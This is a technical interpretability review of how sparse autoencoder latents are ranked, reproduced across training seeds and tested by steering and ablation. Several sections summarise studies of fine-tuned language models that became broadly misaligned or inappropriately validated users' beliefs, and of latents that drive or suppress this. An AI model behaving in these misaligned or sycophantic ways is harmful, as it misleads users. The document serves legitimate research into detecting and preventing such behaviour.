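Take a prompt and a completion $C$ that shows the behaviour. Let $a_t$ be the model's activation vector at prompt token $t$, $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $\bar a$ the average activation vector over many prompts. The component of the activation along the latent's direction is $u_{i,t} = a_t \cdot d_i$, and its average is $\bar u_i = \bar a \cdot d_i$. If $L(u)$ is the loss on $C$ when the component equals $u$, the latent's effect is the change in the loss after replacing the component with its average:

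$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(\bar u_i) - L(u_{i,t})$$

The loss $L$ is higher when $C$ is less probable, so a positive $\Delta L$ means the latent had made $C$ more likely. Calculating $\Delta L$ directly requires a separate run of the model for each latent, which would mean at least 140 million runs for 35 pairs of completions and 2 million latents.

A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this by multiplying the size of the replacement by the slope of the loss. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$, the slope along the latent's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$, and the estimate is

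$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,(u_{i,t} - \bar u_i)$$

The right-hand side is the attribution. If the component is 6, its average is 1 and the slope is −0.02, the attribution is $0.02 \times 5 = 0.10$. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every prompt token, and scoring all 2 million latents then takes only multiplication. The 35 pairs require about 70 backward passes.

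The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the two values. Suppose a latent's effect grows until the component reaches 4 and then levels off. At 6 the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though reducing the component to 1 would remove most of the effect. A method called integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between 6 and 1.

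Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the attribution over the prompt tokens. They then subtracted the value for a completion $C'$ of the same prompt that lacked the behaviour, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are identical whichever completion follows. The difference at each token is therefore

$$-\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'}) \cdot d_i\big)\,(u_{i,t} - \bar u_i)$$

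All of the contrast comes from the gradients. An activation difference between $C$ and $C'$ on those tokens would be zero for every latent, so it could not rank them.

The formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder. It uses the component along a latent's direction, which can be large on tokens where the latent is inactive. Latents with similar directions will therefore get similar attributions, even if they fire on different texts.

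### Attribution against activation difference

The first OpenAI case study used a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the top 100 latents by attribution from the 35 pairs of completions described earlier. For comparison, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. They steered with each latent in both sets, suppressing it in the misaligned model or amplifying it in the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

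More of the latents selected by attribution changed the amount of misalignment, in both directions, and their average effect was larger. A second case study gave the same result, using 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot both comparisons but give no counts.

They call the first result unsurprising, since attribution estimates causal effects and steering tests them. The comparison also changed both the score and what was contrasted. The attribution score contrasted two answers from one model, while the activation score contrasted two models, so part of attribution's advantage could come from the closer match between paired answers. A fairer test would compute both scores on the same pairs of answers, measuring activations on the answer tokens. The activation difference is still the more direct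 measure of what fine-tuning changed inside the model.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies and had the strongest steering effect of all the latents tested, increasing misalignment by 53 percent in one study and undesirable validation by 40 percent in the other. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary, so a researcher who read only those texts might have labelled it "politics". Amplifying it makes the model write aggressive, inflammatory text, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" latent.

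Two unrelated rankings of 2 million latents would almost never put the same latent first, so this result is unlikely to be chance. But a latent that pushes a model towards extreme language might rank high for many kinds of bad answers. Repeating the analysis with a behaviour unrelated to tone, such as arithmetic mistakes, would show how specific the latent is.

### Why activation data cannot settle the question

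Guo and colleagues give a more general reason why activation scores can fail to predict effects. Suppose a model's output is $x_1 + c\,x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero on every prompt in a study. The recorded activations and outputs are then the same for any value of $c$, but steering changes the output by $c$ for each unit added to $x_2$. No statistic calculated from those prompts can reveal $c$, however large a difference it finds or however well it controls false positives. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ does reveal $c$, because researchers compute it from the model itself.

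Activations on real prompts vary in more than one direction, but in far fewer than the model has. Guo and colleagues grouped their evaluation prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts in a group. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, while the activations have thousands of dimensions per token. In the median case, nearly all of the steering push lay outside the directions in which the prompts varied. A larger sample would cover more directions. Activation scores may still be useful clues to the effect of steering, but they do not determine it.

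One example from Guo and colleagues uses Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", where "Turkish" has a probability of 0.349. An activation-based method selected 39 latents for the task. Ablating the first-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this altered the activations only a quarter as much, so that latent had been suppressing the answer. The gradient estimate was close to the measured change in both cases. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the contrast, so it is not a typical case.

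Their wider results were similar. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradient estimates predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions from a linear fit to the activations were right in only 17 to 35 percent, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the fit used only the last token of each prompt, so it predicts no change for a latent that never fires there, and that prediction cannot match an effect in either direction. On held-out prompts, sets of latents selected by attribution also had larger average ablation effects than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or the linear fit.

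### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separated latents that mainly detect something in the text from latents that mainly affect what the model outputs next. They used the logit lens, which projects a latent's direction through the model's output layer, to find the 20 tokens each latent most promotes. They defined a latent's input score as the share of its most activating tokens that are among those 20.

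For the output score, they amplified the latent strongly while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They took the promoted token that ranked highest in the model's predictions and combined its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{original}}$$

$|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A latent scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes one of its promoted tokens almost certain to come next.

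Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in total. Latents in the first half of a model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both. A latent in layer 8 that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

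Most latents scored near zero on at least one of the two measures. Arad and colleagues show this in a scatter plot and don't count the latents that scored higher on both. At most about 40 percent could have scored above 0.01 on both, because about 60 percent had an output score below that. Some of the latents that scored higher on both steer in odd ways. For example, one whose top promoted token is "contact" made the model repeat "lenses". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study, found a related pattern, a slight negative correlation between how well explanations predict a latent's activations and how well they predict its effects.

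A latent can respond strongly and still have a low input score. A latent that fired on every mention of Paris and promoted "France" would have an input score of zero, even though it might have a very high AUC for texts about Paris. The separation of input and output scores is therefore only indirect evidence that activation differences and steering effects rank latents differently.

### How much the output score improves steering

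Arad and colleagues first measured steering by counting how many of a latent's 20 promoted tokens appeared in passages of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Some of the gain is built into the test, because the output score and the steering measure both depend on the same promoted tokens.

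AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The final score is their harmonic mean. The table compares results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
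| SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The abstract reports that filtering the latents gives a two- to threefold improvement over the published result. The improvement over the researchers' own rerun is smaller, about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because the benchmark pairs each concept with one latent, and removing a latent seems to drop its concept from the average instead of counting it as a failure. The output score helps predict which latents will steer well, but it doesn't necessarily help a researcher steer towards a removed concept.

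Researchers could use the output score to rank every latent in a small dictionary. Arad and colleagues report that computing the score takes six seconds per latent on one GPU, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take about 27 hours. One with 2.1 million would take almost five months, so researchers would first have to narrow the candidates with a faster estimate, such as attribution.

### What a claim about a "top latent" has to state

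A reader can interpret a claim about top-ranked latents only if the paper states the score, any filters, the method for combining activations over tokens, the dataset, and the number of latents kept. For scores based on interventions, the paper also has to state the output measured and either the steering strength or the replacement value used in ablation.

Combining several scores can hide which ones a latent did well on. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find latents for a given concept, measures activation rank, selectivity and steering separately, then averages them. A latent that scored 90 on each of the first two and 0 on steering would get 60 overall. The separate scores would show that it is a good detector but has no measured use for steering.

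How a score combines activations across tokens can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose one latent fires once in a 64-token text with an activation of 8, and another fires on 30 tokens with an activation of 2. The first ranks higher by maximum activation (8 versus 2) but lower by average activation (about 0.13 versus 0.94). Gerlach used only the final token of each text, where either latent might be inactive.

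A study that reports how many latents it kept should also report the size of the dictionary and how many latents passed the filters, because 100 latents could be nearly all of 110 eligible ones or the top 2% of 5,000. The cut-off can also determine how many relevant latents a study finds. In Gerlach's lists, relevant latents kept appearing at a roughly steady rate down the ranking, so a study that stopped at rank 10 would have found about a fifth as many as one that stopped at rank 50.

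One could adequately describe the latents in Ma and colleagues' main experiments on Gemma 3 as the 100 with the highest Cohen's $d$ in a dictionary of 16,384, after filtering by $d$, AUC and corrected $p$-value, with $d$ based on each latent's maximum activation in 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 web texts of up to 64 tokens. Adding the names of the text collections, the three thresholds and the number of latents that passed would let another researcher rebuild the list and see which latents it left out.

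## Whether top-ranked latents reappear when the autoencoder is retrained

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can end up with different latents. Most studies rank the latents of a single SAE. If such a study finds that steering with its top latent makes a model give misaligned answers, that result would stand even if no other SAE contained the latent, because it concerns the direction's effect on the model. But the researchers would have less reason to say that the model represents something along that direction, since the latent might instead reflect how one SAE happened to divide up the activations.

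To check, researchers train a second SAE with another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Latent $i$, with direction $d_i$, counts as shared if some direction $d'_j$ in the second SAE is close enough to it:

$$\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j) \geq 0.7$$

The sharing rate is the fraction of latents that pass. Very few would pass by chance, since even the best match among 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine below about 0.15. The threshold is still fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 means the two directions are 46 degrees apart.

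### Sharing across a whole dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, 30 percent of latents were shared in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent in an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Using each latent's best match instead left the fraction almost unchanged, so the one-to-one pairing does not explain these low figures.

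About 35 percent of latents appeared in only one of nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. If every latent had an independent 42 percent chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight others. Some latents therefore reappear in nearly every run, while others reappear in almost none. Even one retraining helps considerably to separate the two kinds, because roughly 60 percent of the latents with no match in one other SAE have no match in any of the eight.

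Firing rate explains part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent in one of the Pythia SAEs fired over 10 million tokens. The latents that fired most often had a match in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than latents with matches in all eight, so a high firing rate doesn't reliably predict that a latent will reappear.

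The sharing rate also depends on how researchers train the SAE. It fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs. Researchers who compare published dictionaries should also check whether the SAEs used the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope release did, so matches between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed.

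### The 50 latents with the largest ablation effects

Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested ten models and found that in seven of them, top-ranked latents reappeared less often than average when the autoencoder was retrained. One might expect them to reappear more often, because if removing a latent does a lot of damage to the model's predictions, the training data should determine its direction quite precisely.

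They trained TopK SAEs on activations from the middle layer of each model, usually with five seeds. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, or between 2,048 and 32,768 latents, with 64 active per token. They then set each latent to zero and ranked the latents by how much this raised the model's prediction error.

In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, few of the top 50 latents had a match in another training run. The share was 5 to 11 percent according to the paper's summary and 4 to 13 percent in its detailed results, compared with 47 to 63 percent for the whole dictionaries. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents drawn at random. A repeat on GPT-2 with ten seeds again gave a share of 5.5 percent for the top 50.

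Delisle and Tan also report rates for the top 10, 150 and 300, so converting these to counts and subtracting gives the rate within each rank band. In GPT-2, 2.75 of the top 50 latents (5.5 percent) and 68.7 of the top 150 (45.8 percent) are shared, which leaves about 66 shared latents among the 100 at ranks 51 to 150. The table gives the same calculation for the nine models with detailed results.

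| Model | Ranks 1–10 | 11–50 | 51–150 | 151–300 | 301 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10% | 4% | 66% | 74% | 45% |
| Pythia-160M | 23% | 11% | 66% | 79% | 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20% | 3% | 76% | 86% | 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20% | 0% | 81% | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 5% | 56% | 85% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 33% | 75% | 83% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 30% | 52% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
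| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 84% | 81% | 79% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 91% | 89% | 79% | 57% |

In the five most affected models, the sharing rate is very low for the first 50 ranks, rises well above the dictionary average by rank 300, and then falls. The expectation that important latents reappear more often is correct for ranks 51 to 300 but badly wrong for the top 50, which studies are most likely to report. In Pythia-6.9B, another run reproduces about two of the top 50 latents and about 215 of the top 300.

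Cumulative rates obscure how sudden the change is. Averaged over these five models, sharing among the top $N$ stays below the dictionary's rate from $N = 10$ until $N$ reaches about 150. It then rises above that rate and returns to it when $N$ covers the whole dictionary. The overall rank correlation between importance and reproducibility also obscures the change. It is weakly positive in every model, between 0.11 and 0.19, because 50 latents barely affect a correlation across thousands.

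In the Gemma models, unlike in GPT-2, the top-ranked latents are the most likely to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. The rates for the top 50 are 87 and 92 percent, and they decline steadily down the list. Studying only the top latents would therefore overestimate how reproducible the rest are in Gemma and underestimate it in GPT-2.

### One direction split among many latents

Delisle and Tan attribute the low rates to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce these values, which help create attention sinks. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention almost regardless of their content. In GPT-2, only about 1.4 percent of tokens have massive activations.

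Even a small number of tokens can account for most of the variance. Suppose 1 percent of activations have a value of 100 along one direction, the rest have a value of zero, and all other directions together have a variance of 3. The variance along that direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99$, or 97 percent of the total. The direction of greatest variance is the first principal component, or PC1. In the ten models, PC1 accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance.

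An SAE trained to minimise squared error has to reconstruct PC1 well, but it can do so in many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $a$ the size of an activation along it. One latent with direction $v$ and activation $a$ is enough. So are two latents that lean away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ on opposite sides, where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u, \qquad \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\, d_+ + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\, d_- = a v$$

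The sideways parts cancel, and the reconstruction is exact for any $u$ and any $\theta$ below 90 degrees. TopK limits how many latents are active, not how strongly they activate, so it doesn't favor the single latent. Different seeds lead to different $u$. If $\theta$ is 70 degrees and the $u$ vectors from two runs are perpendicular, the cosine between their latents is $\cos^2\theta \approx 0.12$, far below the threshold for a match. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles, because together they cover PC1.

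The cancellation also explains why tiles rank so high. Ablating one of the two latents in the example leaves the sideways part of the other uncancelled. The resulting error is $a/(2\cos\theta) \approx 1.46a$, which is larger than the error of $a$ from ablating both. A large error from ablating one latent therefore does not show that the model relies on whatever that latent seems to represent.

Measurements on real SAEs support this account. Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 percent of its active latents, and only 0 to 2.6 percent of them are shared between runs. Latents with almost no alignment to PC1 are shared at the normal rate for their dictionary, and the rare latents that point almost exactly along PC1 reappear in every run. In GPT-2, partially aligned latents filled about 94 percent of the top 50. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent perpendicular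 to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact, this still caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B it caused 71 percent, so cancellation is not the whole explanation there.

Models with more variance along PC1 tend to share fewer of their top 50 latents when the autoencoder is retrained. Across the ten models, the correlation between the percentage of variance along PC1 and the top-50 sharing rate is −0.93. PC1 accounts for the least variance in the two Gemma models, at 70 and 78 percent. Ten models from five families are a small sample, but a comparison within Pythia-1.4B shows the same pattern. In a middle layer, PC1 accounts for 93 to 94 percent of the variance and the top-50 sharing rate is 8 percent. In the final layer, PC1 accounts for 11 percent and the sharing rate is 96 percent.

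### How the ranking method matters

The result also depends on how researchers calculate importance. In the ten-seed GPT-2 experiment, excluding the first token of each text from the ranking raised top-50 sharing from 5.5 to 70 percent, even though the SAEs were the same. The same step should help in Llama-3.1-8B, where excluding the first token cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. It would probably do little in Qwen, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7 percent of the variance without that token.

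Replacing a latent's activation with its average instead of zero makes no real difference. Replacing it only where the latent is active, with other positive values the latent takes, helps in some models. With that method, retrained autoencoders shared 83 percent of their top 50 latents in GPT-2 and 96.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but still only 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

Gemma is less of an exception when latents are ranked by gradient-based scores. When Delisle and Tan ranked them by gradient times activation, top-50 sharing fell from 87 to 45.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B and from 92 to 16 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Both of the lower figures are below the 58 percent for the whole dictionary. The high sharing among Gemma's top latents therefore depends on both the model and the use of ablation scores. This does not directly undermine the attribution method of Dupre la Tour and Mossing, which compares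 the gradients for two answers and so may cancel much of what the answers have in common.

Contrastive scores are probably less affected by tiling, for a similar reason. If massive activations occur at the first token of every text, a tile reaches about the same maximum on reasoning text as on web text, so its Cohen's $d$ stays small. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that Ma and colleagues used for their main experiments may also be less affected. Their unexplained share of variance outside PC1 is typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance, this ratio is about $1/(1-w)$, so PC1 accounts for roughly half the variance, less than in either of the Gemma 2 models above. Even if the risk of tiling is low, researchers would have to retrain these dictionaries to learn whether their top latents reappear.

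### Three remedies

The most thorough remedy is to remove PC1 before training. Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. This preserves the signal the language model needs for its attention sinks without requiring the SAE to reconstruct it.

Another option is to keep PC1 and add a small L1 penalty on the latent activations to the TopK loss. In the example with two latents, the activations add up to $a/\cos\theta$, or $2.9a$ at 70 degrees, compared with $a$ for a single aligned latent, so the penalty discourages heavy tiling. This is also why ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty never showed the problem. In all eight models tested, 95 to 100 percent of their top 50 latents were shared across training runs.

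Researchers who cannot retrain the autoencoder can instead leave latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. Delisle and Tan exclude every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01, which removes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of active latents, and take the top 50 of the rest. The table gives top-50 sharing rates under each remedy. Delisle and Tan tried different penalty strengths on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and the table shows the results at 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

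| Model | No remedy | PC1 removed before training | Activation penalty | Aligned latents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 94.9% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 13% | 83% | – | 87% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4% | 95.5% | – | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | – | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | – | 90.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5% | 81% | – | 81.5% |
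| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 93.5% | – | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | – | 92% |

For sharing alone, excluding the latents aligned with PC1 works about as well as retraining the SAE without PC1. But removing PC1 before training also frees active latents for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in standard SAEs for three of the models were aligned with PC1. Removing PC1 reduced the error outside PC1 by 34 percent in Qwen, though by less than 5 percent in the other models.

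The activation penalty gives the highest sharing rate in GPT-2 and barely changes sparsity or reconstruction error, but it leaves PC1 in the ranking. At a strength of 0.3, latents partially aligned with PC1 still made up 73 percent of the top 50. The number of these latents per SAE grew from about 65 to 1,307, and their sharing rate rose from 3 to 72 percent. The top latents became reproducible even though most of them still helped to reconstruct PC1, so a high sharing rate doesn't prove that a latent represents a separate concept.

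Excluding latents aligned with PC1 also makes the top-ranked latents look less important. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats (the unit of prediction error). Most of the original effect had come from tiles. The exclusion rule could also discard a few useful latents that happen to align with PC1, and researchers would need to inspect the removed latents to find out.

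These figures do not show that the whole dictionary has become reproducible. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, different latents reached the top, but the proportion of all latents that were shared stayed in about the same range, between 44 and 68 percent.

### Recovering the most common features first

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of which latents should reappear. They assume that a model builds each activation from a few members of a fixed set of features, which they call atoms. An atom's prevalence $p_i$ is the probability that it is active on a random input. Their recovery principle states that a sufficiently accurate SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

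$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)}$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the prevalence of the $j$th most common atom and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined prevalence of all atoms too rare to be among the top $m$. An atom common enough to pass this test should appear in every such SAE, whatever the seed, and a larger dictionary should keep the common atoms while adding rarer ones.

The guarantee covers only a small part of a dictionary. If an atom's prevalence falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the dictionary would only double that number. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs in simulations recover many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

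They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. More prevalent latents were more likely to have such matches. When one latent with a match in every larger dictionary and one without were picked at random from dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the first was more prevalent 80 to 92 percent of the time.

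When the autoencoder was retrained with a new seed, 92 percent of latents had a match in a dictionary of 512, 87 percent in one of 4,096 and 54.5 percent in one of 32,768. The falling percentage agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found in larger dictionaries, but the number of matched latents rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. This pattern fits the idea that the extra latents in larger dictionaries represent rarer features. So does the artificial-data experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features.

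### Prevalence and importance give different rankings

The recovery principle need not conflict with the GPT-2 results, where the most important latents are the least reproducible. Prevalence measures how often a feature is active, while ablation importance also depends on how much damage removing the feature does. A feature active on 20 percent of tokens with a strength of 1 contributes $0.2 \times 1^2 = 0.2$ to the average squared size of the activations. One active on 1.4 percent of tokens with a strength of 100 contributes $0.014 \times 100^2 = 140$. An SAE that failed to reconstruct the second feature would therefore have a much larger error than one that missed the first, even though the first is far more prevalent.

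Two of the theorem's assumptions exclude this situation. The first is that the strengths of active atoms lie within a limited range, so rare atoms cannot be far stronger than common ones. The second is that no small group of latents in the dictionary can nearly cancel out, whereas tiles depend on cancellation. The embedding results therefore do not show that the most prevalent latents are reproducible in the middle layers of a language model. Peng and colleagues name those layers' activations as a natural next test.

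Ranking latents by prevalence would not reliably avoid tiles either. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 figures imply that latents aligned with PC1 are active on about 5.5 percent of tokens on average, compared with 2.2 percent for all latents. A few very active latents could account for much of that average, but a researcher who dropped rare latents would probably keep many tiles.

Researchers can measure sharing much more completely than most other properties of latents because, once they have trained a second SAE, comparing all the directions takes little more than a matrix multiplication. They can therefore calculate the rate at every rank without sampling. With 50 latents in a band and a true rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points if the latents are independent. That is small enough to detect a drop like the one in GPT-2, but not a difference of a few points between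 neighbouring bands.

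## Whether causal effects follow the ranking

A short list of latents chosen by a descriptive score, such as an activation difference, will miss the latents that most influence behaviour unless they also score high. In the few studies that intervened on hundreds of ranked latents, some latents with strong effects on behaviour were at the very top of the list, but others ranked in the hundreds.

### Where OpenAI's strongest latents ranked

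The "toxic persona" latent ranked 10th of the 1,000 latents that Wang and colleagues steered, and it had the most control over misalignment. If rank were unrelated to steering effects, the strongest latent would have had a 1 percent chance of ranking in the top ten.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the other end of the same list of 2 million latents, the 1,000 whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. OpenAI added each latent's direction back into the misaligned models, at a fixed strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, and measured how much this realigned the answers. The table shows the ten latents that realigned the answers most, in the post's order.

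| Rank from the bottom | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explanatory content |
| 66 | Sad news |
| 348 | Answers in question-and-answer text |
| 278 | New lines and the start of answers in such text |
| 75 | Quotes in official announcements |
| 505 | Directive advice |
| 135 | Planning advice |
| 950 | Lifestyle advice |
| 860 | Supportive advice from peers |
| 249 | Formal documentation |

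The latent that fell most also had the strongest steering effect. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every misaligned model, while all the other re-aligning latents made the answers less coherent. If the ranking were unrelated to steering effects, the strongest of 1,000 latents would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

The other nine are much more spread out. A cut at 100 would have kept three of the ten, and a cut at 500 would have kept seven. If rank within the 1,000 made no difference, about one of the ten would fall in the first 100, and three or more would do so about 7 percent of the time. The average rank of the ten is 347, compared with an expected 500. So rank seems to predict steering effects somewhat, but too weakly to justify stopping at 100.

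Studying only the first 100 latents would also have changed the interpretation. Seven of the ten latents concern answers, explanations or advice, which is why OpenAI concludes that bad-advice training suppresses a helpful-assistant persona. Only one of those seven ranks in the first 100. The other two strong latents in that range respond to sad news and official quotes. There is good evidence linking that one latent to the assistant persona, since it is the most active of all 2 million on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. But from the first 100 alone, OpenAI would have had little reason to think that a whole group of such latents was involved.

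The strong latents also show little sign of running out at rank 1,000. Three of the ten lie between ranks 501 and 1,000, two of them near the end. If latents this strong continued at the same density, the next thousand ranks would contain about six more. The post reports no steering beyond the cut-off, but researchers could check by steering a random sample of latents from those ranks. At that density, a sample of 500 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one strong latent.

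A latent's measured strength also depends on whether the test tries to misalign a model or re-align it. Many of the latents that were best at re-aligning did little to misalign the original model when OpenAI subtracted them, whereas the misaligned-persona latents worked in both directions. A study that steered only the original model would have missed many of the helpful-assistant latents, whatever their rank.

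### Choosing by activation change alone

The OpenAI studies used activation change to pick candidates and steering to choose among them. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested what happens without the steering step. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice, took the latents whose activation had risen or fallen most, and kept 20 that could both induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in the fine-tuned one.

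Next, they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on moving those 20 latents in the harmful direction. Without the penalty, 40 percent of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. With a very strong penalty, only 2.8 percent were misaligned, but 12 percent were incoherent. Penalising random latents or those with the largest activation changes instead reduced misalignment only partially or not at all. Latents chosen only for changing most were therefore worse targets than those that had also passed the steering tests.

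The 20 tested latents were not the only ones that could produce the behaviour. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. They repeated the search on the newly misaligned model and found other latents in the same layer that could steer it. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower than penalising the first set alone. The new latents came from a separate ranking, so they may not have been near the top of the original one.

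### Ablating the most enriched latents

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tests a different descriptive score, enrichment. For each latent, the researchers found the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor when the latent was active, and they treated that token as the latent's concept. Enrichment is that factor. If "river" follows 0.5 percent of all tokens but 10 percent of those on which a latent fires, the latent has an enrichment of 20 for "river".

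They trained four TopK SAEs on two small Pythia models and took the 150 most enriched latents from each. On separate text, they ablated each latent and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose where the concept came next ($\Delta L_C$) and everywhere else ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$). The test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

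A latent passed if $S$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive, meaning that removing it hurt predictions of its own concept more than other predictions. Of the 600 latents, 191 had concepts too rare in the test text and four had no suitable control. Of the remaining 405, 45 percent passed, ranging from 24 to 58 percent across the four SAEs. Among the controls, 0.5 percent passed.

The controls were latents from the same SAE with similar firing rates and activation strengths but different concepts, and the researchers tested them on the selected latent's concept. If the selected latent predicts "river" and its control predicts "school", the test measures whether removing the control hurts predictions of "river". The control fails even if removing it ruins every prediction of "school". The gap between 45 and 0.5 percent therefore shows that enrichment identifies which concept a latent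 affects, but not that lower-ranked latents lack effects on their own concepts. The matching rule also does not require a control to have low enrichment.

The pass rate fell as the cut-off widened, from 55 percent for the top 10 and top 25 to 52 percent for the top 50 and 45 percent for both the top 100 and the top 150. If the share of testable latents is the same at every rank, these figures give the following approximate rates for separate bands of ranks.

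| Enrichment rank | Latents with a concept-specific ablation effect |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 55% |
| 26–50 | 49% |
| 51–100 | 38% |
| 101–150 | 45% |

The rate may decline a little, but the data are too noisy to be sure. Each band of 50 ranks has about 135 testable latents, which would give a standard error of about four percentage points if the latents were independent. Because many latents share a concept, they are not independent, and the 95 percent interval for the overall rate runs from 29 to 58 percent, about three times as wide as it would be if they were.

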